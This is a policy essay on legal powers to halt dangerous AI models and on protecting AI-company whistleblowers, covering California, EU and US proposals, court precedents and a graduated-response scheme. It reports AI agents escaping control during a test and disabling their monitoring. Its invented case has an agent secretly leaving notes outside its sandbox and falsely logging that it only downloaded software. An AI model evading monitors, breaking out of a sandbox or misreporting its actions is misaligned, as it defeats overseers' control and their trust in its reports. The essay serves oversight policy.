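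AI inspectors could do the same with a model due for release on Friday. They could ask for the tests the company had promised to run, check whether it had run them on this version of the model, and look for results it had left out. Missing tests would show that the company did not yet have the evidence it had promised to collect, but would not prove that the model was dangerous. That might justify delaying the release, but probably not stopping all work on the model.

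The physical limits of an order are also harder to set for an AI model. A mine inspector can clear one tunnel and leave the rest of the mine open, but a model may run in several data centers at once, and a copy may remain on a computer that nobody has mentioned. Before ordering a developer to switch off a model, officials need to know where the copies are and who can restart them.

Nuclear plants and medical laboratories need government permission to operate, so their regulators can suspend that permission when they no longer have enough reason to trust a company. American AI developers generally need no license to train a model, so an agency with the same evidence the NRC had at Peach Bottom might have to prove much more before it could stop a developer.

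## From a report to an emergency order

In early December 2026, no American official had a power designed to stop a dangerous AI model. California had taken one company to court, the federal government had once used export controls, and members of Congress were proposing several kinds of emergency order. The European Commission can restrict a model, but would normally evaluate it first.

### Powers already in force

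California's attorney general can ask a judge to restrain a company, as he did when he sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants binding orders against the practices it considers unlawful, any profits OpenAI made from them, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted one violation for each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI lost control of its agents, the penalties would total about $400,000. A court could count many more violations, such as one for each customer it finds OpenAI misled, but the orders would probably matter more than the money.

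The introduction to the complaint relies very little on insiders. OpenAI itself told investigators of more than 80 incidents, after publicly disclosing only 27. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state also cites OpenAI's own reports that agents working inside the company could disable their monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. The California Department of Justice also quotes current and former employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Their warning is general, and the state's case about the events of July would be about as strong without it.

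Insiders could still become important at trial. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and employees' e-mails could show what executives knew. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A company whose disclosures are used against it may disclose less next time, which would make insiders more valuable.

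The state sued four months after the attack, but California courts can act much faster. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order, sometimes on the day of the request, if sworn statements show that great or irreparable harm would happen before a hearing. The hearing must normally follow within 15 days. An insider could supply one of those statements, but only about what they had seen themselves. The state would also need a legal claim, and it is uncertain whether a model that has not yet harmed anyone could count as a public nuisance.

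The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2026. Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents, and Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the Commission faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

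An insider report could start this process, because the AI Office and the panel can both treat it as a reason to ask questions. It could not replace the evaluation needed for an order to reduce a risk. The Act doesn't require an evaluation before a model is restricted or recalled, only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, so the Commission might argue that an urgent and detailed report was enough. The developer would normally have at least ten working days to respond first, though not in an emergency. It could also challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Article 93 sets no end date for a measure. Its power to restrict or recall applies to models on the market, so the Commission might be unable to stop a training run or restrict a model that a company uses only internally.

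The United States came closest to an emergency order in June 2026, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards to make it find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

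The Amazon researchers were outsiders, and other experts could presumably repeat their method, so their report was easier to check than most insider reports. But the episode shows that officials who are worried enough will use whatever power they have, even one designed for something else, and that an order meant for some users can shut off a model for all of them.

### Powers that Congress is considering

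The most detailed proposal is the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the training, internal use or release of a model that poses a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does.

The bill does not limit the kinds of evidence that can support the first, provisional order, so an insider report could count, and a very good one might be enough. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too immediate to allow it. Before a final order, the Secretary would have to set out the facts in writing and apply any relevant assessment methods the department had published. An insider's uncorroborated account is unlikely to be enough at that stage.

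The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence", a phrase nuclear regulators also use for their immediate orders, and give the company all the information behind the order. A provisional order would end after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever came first. A company that requested a hearing on the first day would therefore be free of the order, or subject to a final one, within about 38 days.

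No court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except to decide whether the law was constitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, a company might lose 45 days without a judge examining the evidence. That is hard to justify when the evidence may be one phone call. The bill's main protection for developers is that the Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

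The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to issue emergency orders to the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. The department could act only after an incident, such as a loss of control, a model hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. An insider who revealed a concealed loss of control could supply the evidence the department needed. If a biologist reported a transcript of a model giving coaching on a virus, that would not meet the requirement, because the transcript would be evidence of a dangerous capability rather than an incident.

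The Kill Switch Act also excludes events during structured testing. The sponsors introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test, but a company in the same position might argue that the bill does not apply. A company could appeal an emergency order within 48 hours and expect an answer five days later, but the order would stay in force during the appeal and would have no set end date. Roll Call reported that a company that ignored the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

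The SAFE AI Act would provide "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The announcement promises due process but gives no standard of evidence and no time limit. Under the discussion draft that the sponsors released on December 2, the Secretary of Commerce's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might help more than the emergency power, because they could start checking an insider report the day it arrived.

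Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. To delay a release, an insider would then only have to raise a question that the company must answer before the regulator approves it, rather than prove that the model is dangerous. But requiring approval before release would not by itself stop a dangerous test inside the company.

Anthropic has given members of Congress its own confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes. Independent evaluators, whom the developers may pay, would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model. The risk would have to meet thresholds like SB 53's and come from a biological weapon,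 a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. An insider would probably have to convince an evaluator before the department could act. The FRONTIER Act also requires independent evaluators to refer an imminent risk within 72 hours, as *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) explains, but the Secretary would not have to wait for them.

The table compares the powers whose procedures are clearest.

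| Power | What officials must show | Length of an order | Who reviews it | What an insider report could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California court order | A legal claim, and urgent harm for a temporary order | Normally up to 15 days before a hearing | A judge decides first | Serve as sworn evidence, if first-hand |
| Article 93 of the EU's AI Act | For an order to reduce a risk, a substantiated concern after an evaluation | No set limit | EU courts | Prompt an evaluation |
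| FRONTIER Act, July text | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then 90 at a time | The Commerce Department, then a court after a final order | Support a provisional order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | No set limit | The Department of Homeland Security | Reveal the incident |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk of one of three kinds | Apparently up to the judge | A judge decides first | Alert an evaluator |

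Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating another bill, which would let the government block some releases and let companies challenge the decision in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The House bills may change too. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim and colleagues report that it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

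### When the evidence is a person

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking property without due process of law, and an order that stops a company from using its own model would very likely count as taking property. Courts usually expect a hearing first, but they make exceptions for emergencies. Three cases show what a developer could demand when the main evidence is an employee's word.

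In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge argued that the government should have given him a hearing before stopping his disability payments, which it did after reading medical reports. The Supreme Court disagreed. It told judges to weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden the safeguard would place on the government and the public.

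Much of this favors acting first when the pause would last a few days. A large developer can survive a lost week far more easily than Eldridge could survive losing his payments, and the dissent noted that his family lost its home. But Eldridge would have received back payments if he had won his hearing, while the FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders provides no compensation for a company the Secretary stops by mistake.

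The Court's reasoning about mistakes is less helpful to a regulator with only one witness. The Court considered written procedures fairly safe in disability cases because those decisions mostly rest on routine reports by doctors. In welfare cases, it said, a witness's honesty is often critical, so a hearing does more good. A firewall log is like a doctor's report, but an engineer's unconfirmed account of what a manager said depends on the engineer's honesty, so the company has a stronger claim to answer it before the regulator takes any lasting action.

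*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) deals more directly with outside support. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, suspended the president of an Iowa bank without a hearing after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the suspension, holding that an agency may sometimes act before a hearing if it has an important reason and "substantial assurance that the deprivation is not baseless or unwarranted". The indictment provided that assurance because an independent body had already found probable cause.

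An insider report is not backed by a grand jury's finding. An outside evaluator's finding would be close to that, and matching records from the victim of an attack might be even better. The Court did not say that every emergency needs an independent finding, but a regulator who acts without one should expect a judge to ask what else made the report believable. The Court accepted that the bank president might wait up to 90 days for a decision after requesting a hearing, but warned that a longer delay could become unconstitutional. The FRONTIER Act's 30 days compare favorably with that limit.

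*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) addressed how much of the government's evidence a company may see. Ralls, owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. President Barack Obama ordered it to sell them on national security grounds without showing it any evidence. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it. The FRONTIER Act would send all lawsuits over orders issued under it to the federal courts in Washington, where that ruling is binding.

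This creates a problem for insiders, since an employee's name is not normally classified. The FRONTIER Act's hearing rule goes further than *Ralls* and requires the Secretary to hand over "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for the insider's identity. If the Secretary relied on the engineer's statement, the company could apparently demand it, and even a copy without a name might reveal who wrote it.

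A regulator can largely avoid this by using the report to find evidence that doesn't depend on the reporter. If inspectors obtain the firewall log themselves, the order can be based on the log, and the company has a fair chance to explain it. Officials should still tell the judge that a report exists and describe its main claims, because hiding it would be misleading, but the engineer's name isn't needed to decide whether test job 7731 reached the internet.

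Some claims can't be checked against a log. If the only evidence of concealment is one person's memory of a conversation, the company can hardly answer without knowing who says it took place. A judge could question the reporter privately, or let the company's outside lawyers see the statement if they promise not to share it with the company. Those are reasonable compromises for an order lasting a few days. For a halt of several months, the regulator should either persuade the reporter to testify openly or find other evidence.

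### Should one report ever be enough?

The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders come closest to the view that one credible report can justify a short pause. Supporters can argue that a pause does little harm compared with a disaster, and that an order may only help in the first days, when officials know least. Critics can fairly answer that 45 days is not short, and that the power would let one mistaken employee interrupt the work of thousands. Supporters could accept a much shorter limit, and could point out that a detailed report with an original log is stronger evidence than an employee's word alone.

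Anthropic's draft is stricter, requiring an evaluator's finding and a judge's agreement before the government can halt anything. *Mallen* gives this approach legal support, as do the cases from mining, nuclear power and food, in which inspectors always confirmed something before an agency stopped work. Its weakness is that evaluators mostly see what the company shows them. Insiders are most useful when a company is hiding something, and an evaluator paid by that company may be slow to look for it. Defenders of the stricter rule can reply that corroboration need not take long, since a call to the owner of an outside server might provide it in an hour.

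The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what to do in the hours or days before anyone can check the report. If a model is due for release in a month, both would send inspectors and wait. If the model may break out again tonight, officials under the stricter rule can only make a request to the company.

Others would give the government no power to halt a model. OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026 would let a federal office evaluate models but not block them, and would rely instead on companies' liability for severe harm. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the blueprint, calls the liability rule the hardest part of it to pin down. After the June export controls, some people in the tech industry also worried that officials might restrict their technology on a whim. Bot Mutiny, quoting Politico, describes the controls as the product of "a whirlwind series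 of phone calls".

Opponents of an emergency power have three serious arguments: officials may misunderstand a test result, a president could use a safety order to punish a company for something else, and a pause in California does not slow a developer in China. Companies also sometimes stop on their own, as OpenAI did when it canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

But liability works only after the harm, and a catastrophe could easily cost more than a company is worth. The fear of abuse is also a reason to write a careful law, because the government acted in June without one. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would forbid federal agencies to suspend a model for catastrophic risk except through the process each sets out. If courts enforced that rule, a developer might be safer from arbitrary orders than it is now. Opponents can reply that the government would use the power more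 often if it were easier to use. Time limits and quick review by a judge are the best protection against that.

The competition argument is stronger against a suspension of several months than against a pause of a few days. Some Republicans seem willing to accept the competitive risk. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

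On balance, one report should be able to justify only a very short pause on a single activity, and only if serious harm could happen before inspectors can check the claim.

### A graduated scheme

The scheme in this table combines elements of the bills, court cases and inspection practices. No government has adopted it, and American regulators would need a new law to use it.

| Evidence | Strongest response | When it lapses | Who reviews it |
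|---|---|---|---|
| A general warning, or a rumor with nothing to check | Call the reporter and keep the report on file | No order to lapse | A second official, whenever a similar report arrives |
| One specific, unconfirmed report from someone in a position to know | Order the company to preserve records, and inspect them | After 30 days, unless inspectors find something | A senior official outside the investigation |
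| The same, if serious harm could happen before inspectors finish | Pause one activity or require one safeguard | After 5 days | A judge, within 24 hours |
| Independent evidence for the main claim, if the danger is still present | Continue the pause, delay a release or require safeguards | After 21 days | A hearing officer, within 7 days, then a judge |
| A finding of serious danger by outside evaluators, after the company has given its explanation | Suspend training, use or release as far as the danger extends | After 90 days, renewable on a new finding | A federal court |

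The five days come from workplace safety law and the 90 from the FRONTIER Act. The 21 days are a guess at how long evaluators need for a focused set of new tests, and a legislature could reasonably choose a different number.

A report moves down the table only when the evidence improves, no matter how frightening the claim is. A greater danger is a reason to work faster and, within each row, to act at a lower probability.

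The five-day pause needs extra conditions, since it is the step most open to misuse. An official must have spoken to the reporter and know who they are, although the company doesn't need to know. An anonymous letter could therefore lead to an inspection but not to a pause, unless inspectors confirmed something in it. The agency must also have asked the company to deal with the danger voluntarily, unless asking would be dangerous. It can't renew the pause on the same evidence.

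That last condition gives a company a reason to stall until the five days run out. The judge should therefore be able to add another five days if the company has withheld records that inspectors demanded. The company can end the pause early by showing that the claim is false, so a developer with good logs should rarely be paused for the full five days over a false claim.

Five days will often be too short for new tests of a dangerous capability, but officials do not need to finish those tests to reach the next row. If the original transcript exists and an independent expert agrees that it contains serious help with a weapon, the main claim has independent support and the agency can delay a release for up to 21 days.

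### One report, day by day

Suppose Congress had enacted this scheme before the network engineer's report about test job 7731 and its 14 outside connections arrived on Monday, November 16. Everything that follows is invented.

On Monday morning an official phones the engineer, who says the firewall rule meant to block such connections was still off on Sunday night. The claim is specific, and the engineer was in a position to know, so the agency orders the company to preserve its records. To avoid identifying the engineer, it asks for records of every outside connection from every test job in November. It also asks the company to confirm by 6 p.m. that its test networks cannot reach the internet.

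At six the company's lawyer replies that the company is looking into it. More tests of the same model are due to start at ten. Officials do not know whether the connections came from an escape or a software update, but whatever happened could happen again that night. They order a five-day pause on tests of the model on any network that can reach the internet. Training, tests on isolated networks and preparations for Friday's release continue.

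A judge reviews the pause on Tuesday. She reads the engineer's statement in private and tells the company's lawyer what it claims but not who made it. The lawyer says the connections were software updates. The judge asks for the update records, but the lawyer does not have them yet, so the judge leaves the pause in place. She agrees that tests can resume on any network once inspectors have checked that it is isolated.

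The owner of the outside address sends its own records on Wednesday. Eleven of the 14 connections were ordinary downloads, so the company was mostly right. The other three were uploads that the company can't explain, and its own traffic data show them too. Records from a machine that neither the engineer nor the company controls now support the engineer's main claim.

On Thursday inspectors read the transcript of the job. The agent had left notes at the outside address for later test jobs to find, then written in its log that it had only downloaded software. The company has restored the firewall rule, so the tests are no longer dangerous and the agency lifts its pause on them. But customers will give the released model access to the internet, and nobody knows whether it will hide its actions from them too, so that evening the agency delays the release for up to 21 days.

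At the hearing the following Tuesday, the company argues that the version it plans to sell has a monitor that the test version lacked. This is a good argument, and the evaluators can test it. By December 4 they have run the release version 300 times with the monitor on and seen no hidden notes, but they have seen two with it off. Three hundred clean runs can't rule out a rate of nearly 1%, so the monitor has to stay on. The company adds a promise to keep it on to its published safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow, and the agency ends the delay six days early.

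The company has lost two weeks of sales because of one employee's report and three uploads. If the address owner's records had instead shown 14 ordinary downloads, the pause would have ended on Wednesday afternoon, and the company would have lost two nights of some tests. The official who ordered the pause on Monday evening could not have known what the records would show.

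## Protecting the reporter once the government acts

In the invented case of test job 7731, the judge kept the network engineer's name from the company. But the company could infer from the pause that somebody had spoken, and roughly what about. Managers could start searching their access records for the source that night. Suppose 60 people can see traffic on the test network, nine of them opened the log after November 12, and two of those nine also looked at the closed security ticket. If one of the two recently missed a promotion and is leaving for a competitor, the managers will probably assume that person was the source and stop looking.

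An emergency order exposes its source more than ordinary enforcement does. An agency with a year to act can wait until dozens of people have heard about an incident, or check it during a routine inspection. When a model may break out again tonight, officials have to act while only a few people know. A narrow order also reveals more about the source than a broad one. Pausing only one model's tests on internet-connected networks does the company little harm, but it narrows the list of possible sources much more than pausing all testing would.

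The managers may also guess wrong and punish the other person who opened the ticket. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, covers employees if their employer believes they reported a breach of law, so this colleague might have a claim without having spoken to the government.

### Keeping the name from the company

The official who takes the call can file the reporter's name separately and use a number everywhere else. Before anyone contacts the company, the official should ask who else knew about the event and whether the reporter opened any records their job did not require. The main drawback of this secrecy is that fewer officials can judge whether the reporter is credible. German intelligence kept American officers from interviewing Curveball, which helped keep his story from being discredited. A second official should therefore question the reporter directly, even if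 the inspectors who visit the company never learn the name.

Officials can't promise that a reporter's name will stay secret. American courts let the government withhold an informer's identity, but in *Roviaro v. United States* (1957) the Supreme Court held that this privilege must give way when the identity would help the accused's defense or is essential to a fair decision. Officials should tell the reporter this before taking a statement, so the reporter can choose how much to say.

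Broad requests, like the one for every outside connection in November, hide the reporter better if officials also send them to three other developers, because the company then can't be sure that anyone reported it. The company will still notice if the first such request in a year arrives four days after an incident. The method works much better for an agency that sends similar requests every month, though these take up staff time at companies that have done nothing wrong.

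Officials can also rebuild the evidence from the company's own records and base the order on those. They should avoid quoting a leaked memo word for word, since a company can give each employee a slightly different version and use the quoted wording to identify the reporter. Rebuilding the evidence mostly weakens the company's defense. If the engineer knew that a manager had approved the firewall change and left that out of the report, the company has no chance to ask why. American drug investigators have been criticized for "parallel construction", in which they build a second trail of evidence to conceal the first from the defense and sometimes from the court. Officials can avoid the worst of this by telling the judge about the report, because the judge can then question the engineer even though the company can't.

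If the judge needs a statement from the reporter, the government can file it under seal. Whistleblowers who sue over fraud against the federal government already start this way. Their lawsuits stay sealed for at least 60 days while officials investigate, and judges often extend the period. The whistleblower's name usually becomes public eventually, though. Sealing also prevents the public from seeing why the government stopped a company. A judge could partly address this by publishing a redacted version once the danger has passed.

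If these protections keep the reporter's identity secret, the company can answer a retaliation claim by saying that it didn't know who reported it. The agency can help by giving the reporter a dated receipt and by ordering the company to preserve records of any search for the source, which would show whom the managers suspected and when. Some reporters may decide that they are safer if the company knows their name from the start, and the agency should let them choose.

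### Getting a fired reporter back to work

Once a company has fired the reporter, secrecy is of little use, and the most valuable remedy is often a quick return to work. *Brock v. Roadway Express* (1987) shows how far the government can go before a full hearing. Roadway fired a truck driver, Jerry Hufstetler, in November 1983, alleging that he had disabled lights on his truck to collect extra pay while he waited for repairs. Hufstetler said the company was punishing him for complaining about safety. In January 1985, after an investigation, the Labor Department ordered Roadway to reinstate him temporarily, as a federal truck safety law allowed.

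The Supreme Court allowed such reinstatement orders before a full hearing, as long as one follows promptly. The company has no right to cross-examine the employee's witnesses before the reinstatement, but the department must tell it what the employee alleges and the substance of the supporting evidence, and must let it reply in writing and meet the investigator. The Court held that the department had acted unconstitutionally by refusing to tell Roadway what its evidence was.

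The procedure would fit a dispute at an AI developer, but it would be too slow. Hufstetler waited more than a year for his order, by which time a five-day pause would be long over. SB 53 lets a covered employee ask a court for temporary relief, which could be much quicker.

Mistaken reinstatement is also riskier for an AI company than for a trucking firm, because a safety researcher may regain access to model weights that a foreign government would like to steal, while a driver regains only a truck. If the company accuses the researcher of leaking, a judge could order full pay and continued vesting of shares while keeping the researcher away from secret systems. That would protect the researcher's income, but the regulator would lose someone who can see what the company does next.

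An emergency order could avoid some of these disputes by requiring the company to tell the regulator before it dismisses anyone who worked on the test in question. If the rule covered everyone on three shifts for 90 days, it would not identify the engineer. The company would have to write down its reasons while the events were recent. It could still remove someone immediately for theft or violence, but ordinary dismissals would take longer, so the group should stay small.

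### The agreements that kept OpenAI's former staff quiet

Some employees who criticize their company risk losing shares as well as a salary. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, had to choose between nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned and his freedom to criticize the company. He refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and the company backed down after press coverage. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for staff and said it was removing some of the harsher language from its agreements.

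That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

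The letter described no particular incident, so an official could not have acted on it directly. Platformer expected readers to interpret it according to their existing views of the AI safety movement. The letter's complaint about secrecy was easier to check because the agreements were in writing. Anonymous whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and five lawmakers led by Senator Brian Schatz asked OpenAI whether its agreements had discouraged employees from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers From OpenAI*. Two other members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's whistleblower protections.

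The dispute shows that publicity can change a written policy within weeks. Outsiders find it much harder to tell whether a company has fired someone for speaking out, as OpenAI's dismissals before and after the dispute have shown.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

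In September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improves its performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected that someone had leaked internal details. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, says the company suspected them of passing model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

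OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo it gave to NPR, the company said that it does not fire people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations. OpenAI had some reason to be strict about secrets, since the authorities had arrested one of its engineers weeks earlier for allegedly bugging a meeting room.

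The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and deny being The Information's source. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. In their letter, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

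Wang gave a different account. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. The company had once given her access for recruiting, and she said the IT department never removed it despite her request. According to Koch, she said she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three, or that two of them had worked on the investigation of its most serious known incident. The public does not know what information they shared, which policies they broke or whether OpenAI has treated other employees the same way. The company reportedly found disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. A leaker would want to use these, but so might anyone who is careful about security, and messages that are gone can't show whether the sender leaked anything. The conclusion may also be different for Wang than for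 the other two.

In late October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. Their letter, which set a deadline of November 13, also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. As of early December, none of the three researchers appears to have sued, and no court or agency is known to have decided whether the firings were retaliation.

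### Why retaliation is hard to prove

In court, the researchers might first struggle to show that the law protected what they did. SB 53 does not protect reports made to METR. The researchers had also argued internally that people should be able to follow how AI models reason, but a court might treat that as either a report of a specific danger or an opinion about research policy.

The researchers would then have to show that the company fired them because of the report. AI developers have many rules about information, and people who work with outsiders every day probably break one occasionally, so an employer who wants to get rid of someone can often find a real violation. The most useful evidence would be how the company treated other people who broke the same rules. If ten engineers also used disappearing messages with friends at other laboratories and OpenAI fired only the safety researchers,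 its explanation would look weak. But the company holds the disciplinary records, and the researchers would probably have to sue to see them.

A firing can also have two causes. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and another safety researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said the company told him it fired him, rather than warning him, because of his memo to the board about security. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* treats this account as evidence of retaliation. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to the firing. If his account is right, he could have broken a rule and still suffered retaliation. He would then have a good case under a law like SB 53, which requires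 only that the report contributed to the firing.

The timing of a firing helps show whether it was retaliation, but is rarely conclusive. OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues reasonably conclude that almost nobody could prove this was retaliation, though an outsider could not prove that it wasn't, either.

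One such dispute reached court in June 2026, when Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued it, alleging that it had fired him for trying to put safeguards on its chatbot, Grok, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). Kim says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to present on safety to its leaders, as Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports. SB 53's protections did not take effect until January 2026, so he will probably have to rely on older law. He sued about nine months after the firing, and an employee who needs protection during a five-day pause can't wait that long.

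### Protection outside California

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers nationwide who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. A similar standard has protected federal employees for decades, and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe. The bill lacks SB 53's limits on the kind and scale of danger, so it would cover the engineer who learns that criminals could use a model to attack hospitals. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo.

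In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so this gave the proposal its best chance. Sayidali and colleagues say that the amendment extends protection to contractors and strengthens the remedies. Outside testers who find a falsified log would benefit most, because SB 53 does not cover them.

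The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan proposal, was still a draft in August 2026. Sayidali and colleagues welcome its whistleblower section more cautiously, calling it progress only "to an extent". They credit all three proposals with protecting anyone who reasonably believes what they report, whether to the company or the government, and with banning agreements that force employees to arbitrate future disputes.

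Arbitration can keep retaliation claims out of public view. An employee who agreed to it when joining the company may have to argue a retaliation claim before a paid arbitrator, with no jury and often no public record. If a developer punished five people for similar reports, a regulator might never learn that the cases were related. Federal law generally makes these agreements binding, and a state cannot easily override it, so Congress is much better placed than California or New York to fix this problem.

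New York already protects people in every industry who report dangers, even when the activity is legal. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers employees, former employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe that an activity breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. Telling the employer could ruin a surprise inspection, but the law makes exceptions, including when the danger is imminent and serious or when the reporter reasonably fears that the employer would destroy evidence.

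The European Union protects more kinds of people, but its protection is for reports of breaches of law. Its Whistleblower Directive covers employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants and colleagues who help a reporter. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so many dangers would also be breaches. Once an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove it had another good reason. OpenAI would face that burden if it fired a researcher in Dublin after a protected report.

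In November 2025, the AI Office opened an encrypted reporting channel that lets a person stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions. The directive forbids officials to reveal a reporter's identity without consent, except when an investigation or court case requires it, for example to let the accused company defend itself. In those cases, officials must normally warn the reporter first and explain why. A researcher in San Francisco can use the channel too, but would probably have to rely on American law if their employer fired them.

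| Law or proposal | Who is protected | What they can report | Forced arbitration | Main remedies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI companies' employees | Breaches of federal law; substantial and specific dangers; security weaknesses | Banned | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Introduced in May 2025; not law |
| Defense bill amendment | Employees and contractors | Nearly the same | Banned | Stronger, according to Sayidali and colleagues | Offered in June 2026; not law |
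| New York section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Not banned | Reinstatement, back pay, and punitive damages for willful retaliation | In force |
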